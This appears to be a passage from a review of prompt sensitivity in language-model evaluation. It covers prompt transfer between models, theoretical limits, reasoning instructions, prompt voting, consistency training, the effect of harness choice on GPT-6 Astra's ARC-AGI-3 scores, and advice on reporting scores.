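| *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) | Optimised system prompts between 11 models, on the hardest part of ANLI | Average accuracy fell by 1.4% |
| *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) | Prompts from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 | Usually a gain, but smaller than on DeepSeek-V3, with a few losses |
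| *APO-DD* (2026) | Prompts for separating overlapping conversations, from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma-4-12B | Some did worse than the starting prompt |
| *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) | Prompts for questions about images, from three models to Qwen3.5-4B | Beat one rival method's prompts for that model by 1.2 to 2.8 points |
| *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) | Worked examples cut down to the minimum each of six models needed | Two models' prompts worked on all the others, one model's on none |

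The result for images is the most encouraging, though even there a prompt optimised on Qwen3.5-4B by the same method averaged 75.0, against about 71.5 to 73.1 for the imported prompts. Advice on how to do a task can evidently help several models, but a prompt tuned to one model usually also contains adjustments that only that model needs.

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) suggests why transfer between tasks is also unreliable. It compares the edits that search methods made to prompts with the scores that followed. Telling the model to work in steps or check its thinking was associated with better results on logical and sequential tasks, while making the prompt more complex was associated with worse results in mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts. These are correlations, so the edits may not have caused the differences. If they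 did, a prompt containing all the advice that helps on some tasks would also contain advice that hurts on others.

### What theory can and can't promise

In theory, prompts can do more than these experiments suggest. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2024), Qiu and colleagues proved that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt and enough room to write out its intermediate steps. The prompt acts as a program and the transformer as the computer that runs it. Petrov and colleagues (2024) proved that a fixed transformer can also approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given a suitable prefix made of arbitrary vectors instead of words.

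Both results show only that each function has a prompt that makes the transformer compute it, and the prompt may differ from one function to the next. One could write a single prompt that told the transformer to run any program included in the question, but people rarely include a program for answering the question they ask.

The proofs also use transformers designed for the purpose, and a model trained on ordinary text may not be able to run every program that someone could write in a prompt. The proofs do not provide a practical way to find the right prompt for a trained model either. A prompt that makes GPT-4 play perfect chess might exist, but it could be far too long to use or impossible to find.

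There is a further limit for questions of fact. A program can work out the thousandth prime number from the rules of arithmetic, but not the name of Love and Money's bass player, Bobby Paterson, so either the model's weights contain enough information to produce his name or the prompt has to supply it. If prompts can be of any length and content, a universal prompt for any finite test is easy to write, because it can list the answers. The idea is only interesting under a restriction like the one used by Greenblatt and colleagues, who don't allow a prompt to provide the ability being tested. The theorems don't settle whether a trained model has a universal prompt of that kind.

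### Telling the model to think

An instruction to think applies to almost any question and supplies no facts. In Battle and Gollapudi's experiments, such an instruction mattered much more than the wording of the system prompt. With no system prompt, Llama2-70B solved 18% of the maths problems when it had to answer immediately and 63% when the template made it reason first. With reasoning, scores with the 60 system prompts differed by at most 8 points. Thinking also recovered about half of the Wikipedia facts that leading models could complete but not recall directly.

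But an instruction to think adds little for models that already think by default, as Ma and Hewitt found. Step-by-step prompts also lowered scores on some datasets, according to a 2023 report on Google's PaLM 2 that Battle and Gollapudi cite. The instruction is a good default, but the results so far don't show that it's the best prompt for every question.

### Combining several prompts

If no single prompt is best, an evaluator can use several and combine the answers. In the grid at the start of this section, the model answers each question correctly under two of the three prompts, so a majority vote gets all three questions right even though no prompt scores above 67%. Sadrieh describes an earlier method, Ask Me Anything, that turns each question into several differently worded ones and combines the answers, giving more weight to prompts that seem more reliable. Using more prompts takes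 more compute, since the model has to answer every version.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose each question in the grid is answered correctly under just one prompt, and the other two prompts produce the same wrong answer. Each prompt then scores 33% and the vote scores zero. Voting is therefore a good way to reduce random variation between prompts, but it would discard facts that appear only under one unusual framing.

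The alternative is to choose the right prompt for each question in advance, which is difficult. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, had two open models write nine rewordings for each of 11,469 trivia questions, then tried to predict which versions a model would answer correctly. When they prompted the models to predict this for TriviaQA questions, the predictions were right 47% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. One of the models, LLaMA 3.1, hardly ever predicted failure. A classifier trained on the data reached about 66%, but this may overstate how well it could choose between wordings, because it could score well just by recognising hard questions.

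Some of the rewordings also changed the question. One model could name Khartoum as the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, but answered "Sudan's confluence" when asked for a "geographical location". That answer is vague but reasonable for the reworded question.

A single prompt could also tell the model to choose its own framing. Diskind and colleagues came close to this with their prompt for choosing a language, which was the same for every question but led to different framings for different facts. This prompt raised accuracy, but many attempts spread across languages together produced far more right answers. Lucky guesses account for some of that difference, though nobody knows how much.

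To measure what a single prompt misses, researchers would need to compare the knowledge drawn out by the best prompt they can find with the total that many framings reliably draw out. If a gap remained after a serious search, that would be evidence against a universal prompt for that model, though someone could still find a better prompt later.

### Training away the sensitivity

A universal prompt would matter less if models were trained to answer consistently whatever the wording. The usual approach is to train on several wordings of each instruction, because a model trained on only one may learn the format along with the task. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs for Low-Resource Offensive Language* (2026) describes training models on one of eleven kinds of prompt to detect offensive Danish, then testing them on the other ten. Models trained on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank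 prompts gained almost nothing on the other kinds. Training on prompts about the intent or impact of a message carried over better.

Sadrieh found that different wordings can also interfere with each other during training. For each wording, the training process calculates a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each parameter. In a model with 1 billion parameters, for 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings of the same instruction called for adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their strength.

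He developed two ways of reducing this interference. The first, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest 20% of the adjustments for each wording during training. For each remaining parameter, it finds the direction with the greater total weight across wordings and averages only the adjustments in that direction. The second, Prompt-DARE, discards a random 20% instead and scales up the rest to compensate.

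To measure the effect, he calculated how much the model's score on each question varied between templates, leaving out questions it got wrong every time. When answers are simply right or wrong, the variance for a question answered correctly under a share q of the templates is

q(1 − q)

The variance is 0.25 if the model is right under half the templates, 0.09 if it is right under nine in ten, and zero if it is right under all of them. In the two smallest models, both methods roughly halved the average variance compared with the other training methods tested. They lowered accuracy somewhat in one of these models but achieved the best accuracy of any method in the other.

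The methods had no such advantage in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained all the weights of the small models but only a small add-on to the larger ones, and he suspects that the add-on explains the missing advantage. He didn't train all the weights of a larger model, so size may also have mattered.

A model can answer consistently without knowing the right answer. Sadrieh examined six questions on which an ordinary model's answers had varied widely. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but for one of those four the answer was always wrong. On that question, the training may have removed an occasional right answer instead of spreading it to every template. Consistency does make a model easier to test, because a single prompt gives a fair idea of how it will do under others. But large differences between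 templates remained. Across all his training methods, the average gap between a model's best and worst template was 34% to 57% of its average score, depending on the model.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

Setup still matters for the strongest models. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people. A harness, which is software, passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

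| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and has the model select which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress the conversation when it gets long. Astra scored higher using the Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than using the Standard harness with maximum effort.

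OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and compressed old text instead of deleting it. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize itself ran both tests of Astra.

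These results are evidence about setup more than about prompt sensitivity in the usual sense, because a harness also determines what the model can remember and how much of its earlier work it can use. Taking away most of a person's working after every move would lower their score too, but it wouldn't show how they respond to differently worded questions. The practical lesson is still similar. An evaluator who had run only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what Astra could do with better support, and rewording the instructions might not have revealed the mistake.

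Comparing scores from different setups can also exaggerate an improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement but smaller than the reports suggested.

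### What to infer and what to report

If a model fails under one prompt, an evaluator can conclude only that it fails under that prompt. Failure under many prompts supports a broader claim, but only about prompts of the same kind. For example, if 10% of ordinary wordings worked, 30 picked at random would all fail only about 4% of the time, so an evaluator who sees all 30 fail can conclude that the true share is probably lower. But the evaluator still wouldn't know whether the model would succeed with a kind of prompt that wasn't tested, such as a game record, another language or a system prompt.

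Before claiming that a model lacks a fact, an evaluator should also let it reason before answering, ask about the fact in both directions, and test whether the model can complete the fact in context. Further training on other facts can reveal whether a general problem is limiting the model's answers. None of these checks proves that the fact is missing, but each makes it less likely that the prompts caused the failure.

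Which score to report depends on who will use it. The mean across ordinary prompts is the best guide to what the public will experience, since people phrase their questions in many ways. It should be reported with a measure of spread, because two models with the same mean can differ greatly in reliability.

When a single failure can do serious harm, as in medical advice, the worst prompts matter more. But the lowest score tends to fall as an evaluator tries more prompts, so a low percentile, such as the score that 95% of prompts exceed, is easier to compare between studies.

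Evaluators should report the best prompt's score when they want to know what a model could do for someone determined to get the most from it. This matters to a company that will use one carefully tuned prompt and to anyone assessing whether a model has a dangerous ability. Evaluators should choose the prompt on one set of questions, report its score on another, and say how many prompts they tried.

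The choice of prompt can change which model looks best. With the same simple prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3% of chess puzzles, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark each solved about 32%. With the best prompt that Lesort and colleagues found for each model, Flash Lite solved the most. A business would therefore prefer Flash Lite only if it were willing to search for a good prompt.

The share of questions that a model gets right under at least one prompt measures something else again, and evaluators shouldn't report it without repeated trials or an estimate of how many correct answers were lucky. If they published the result for every question under every prompt, other researchers could calculate any of these figures and see whether the prompts brought out different facts or just changed how reliably the model recalled the same ones.
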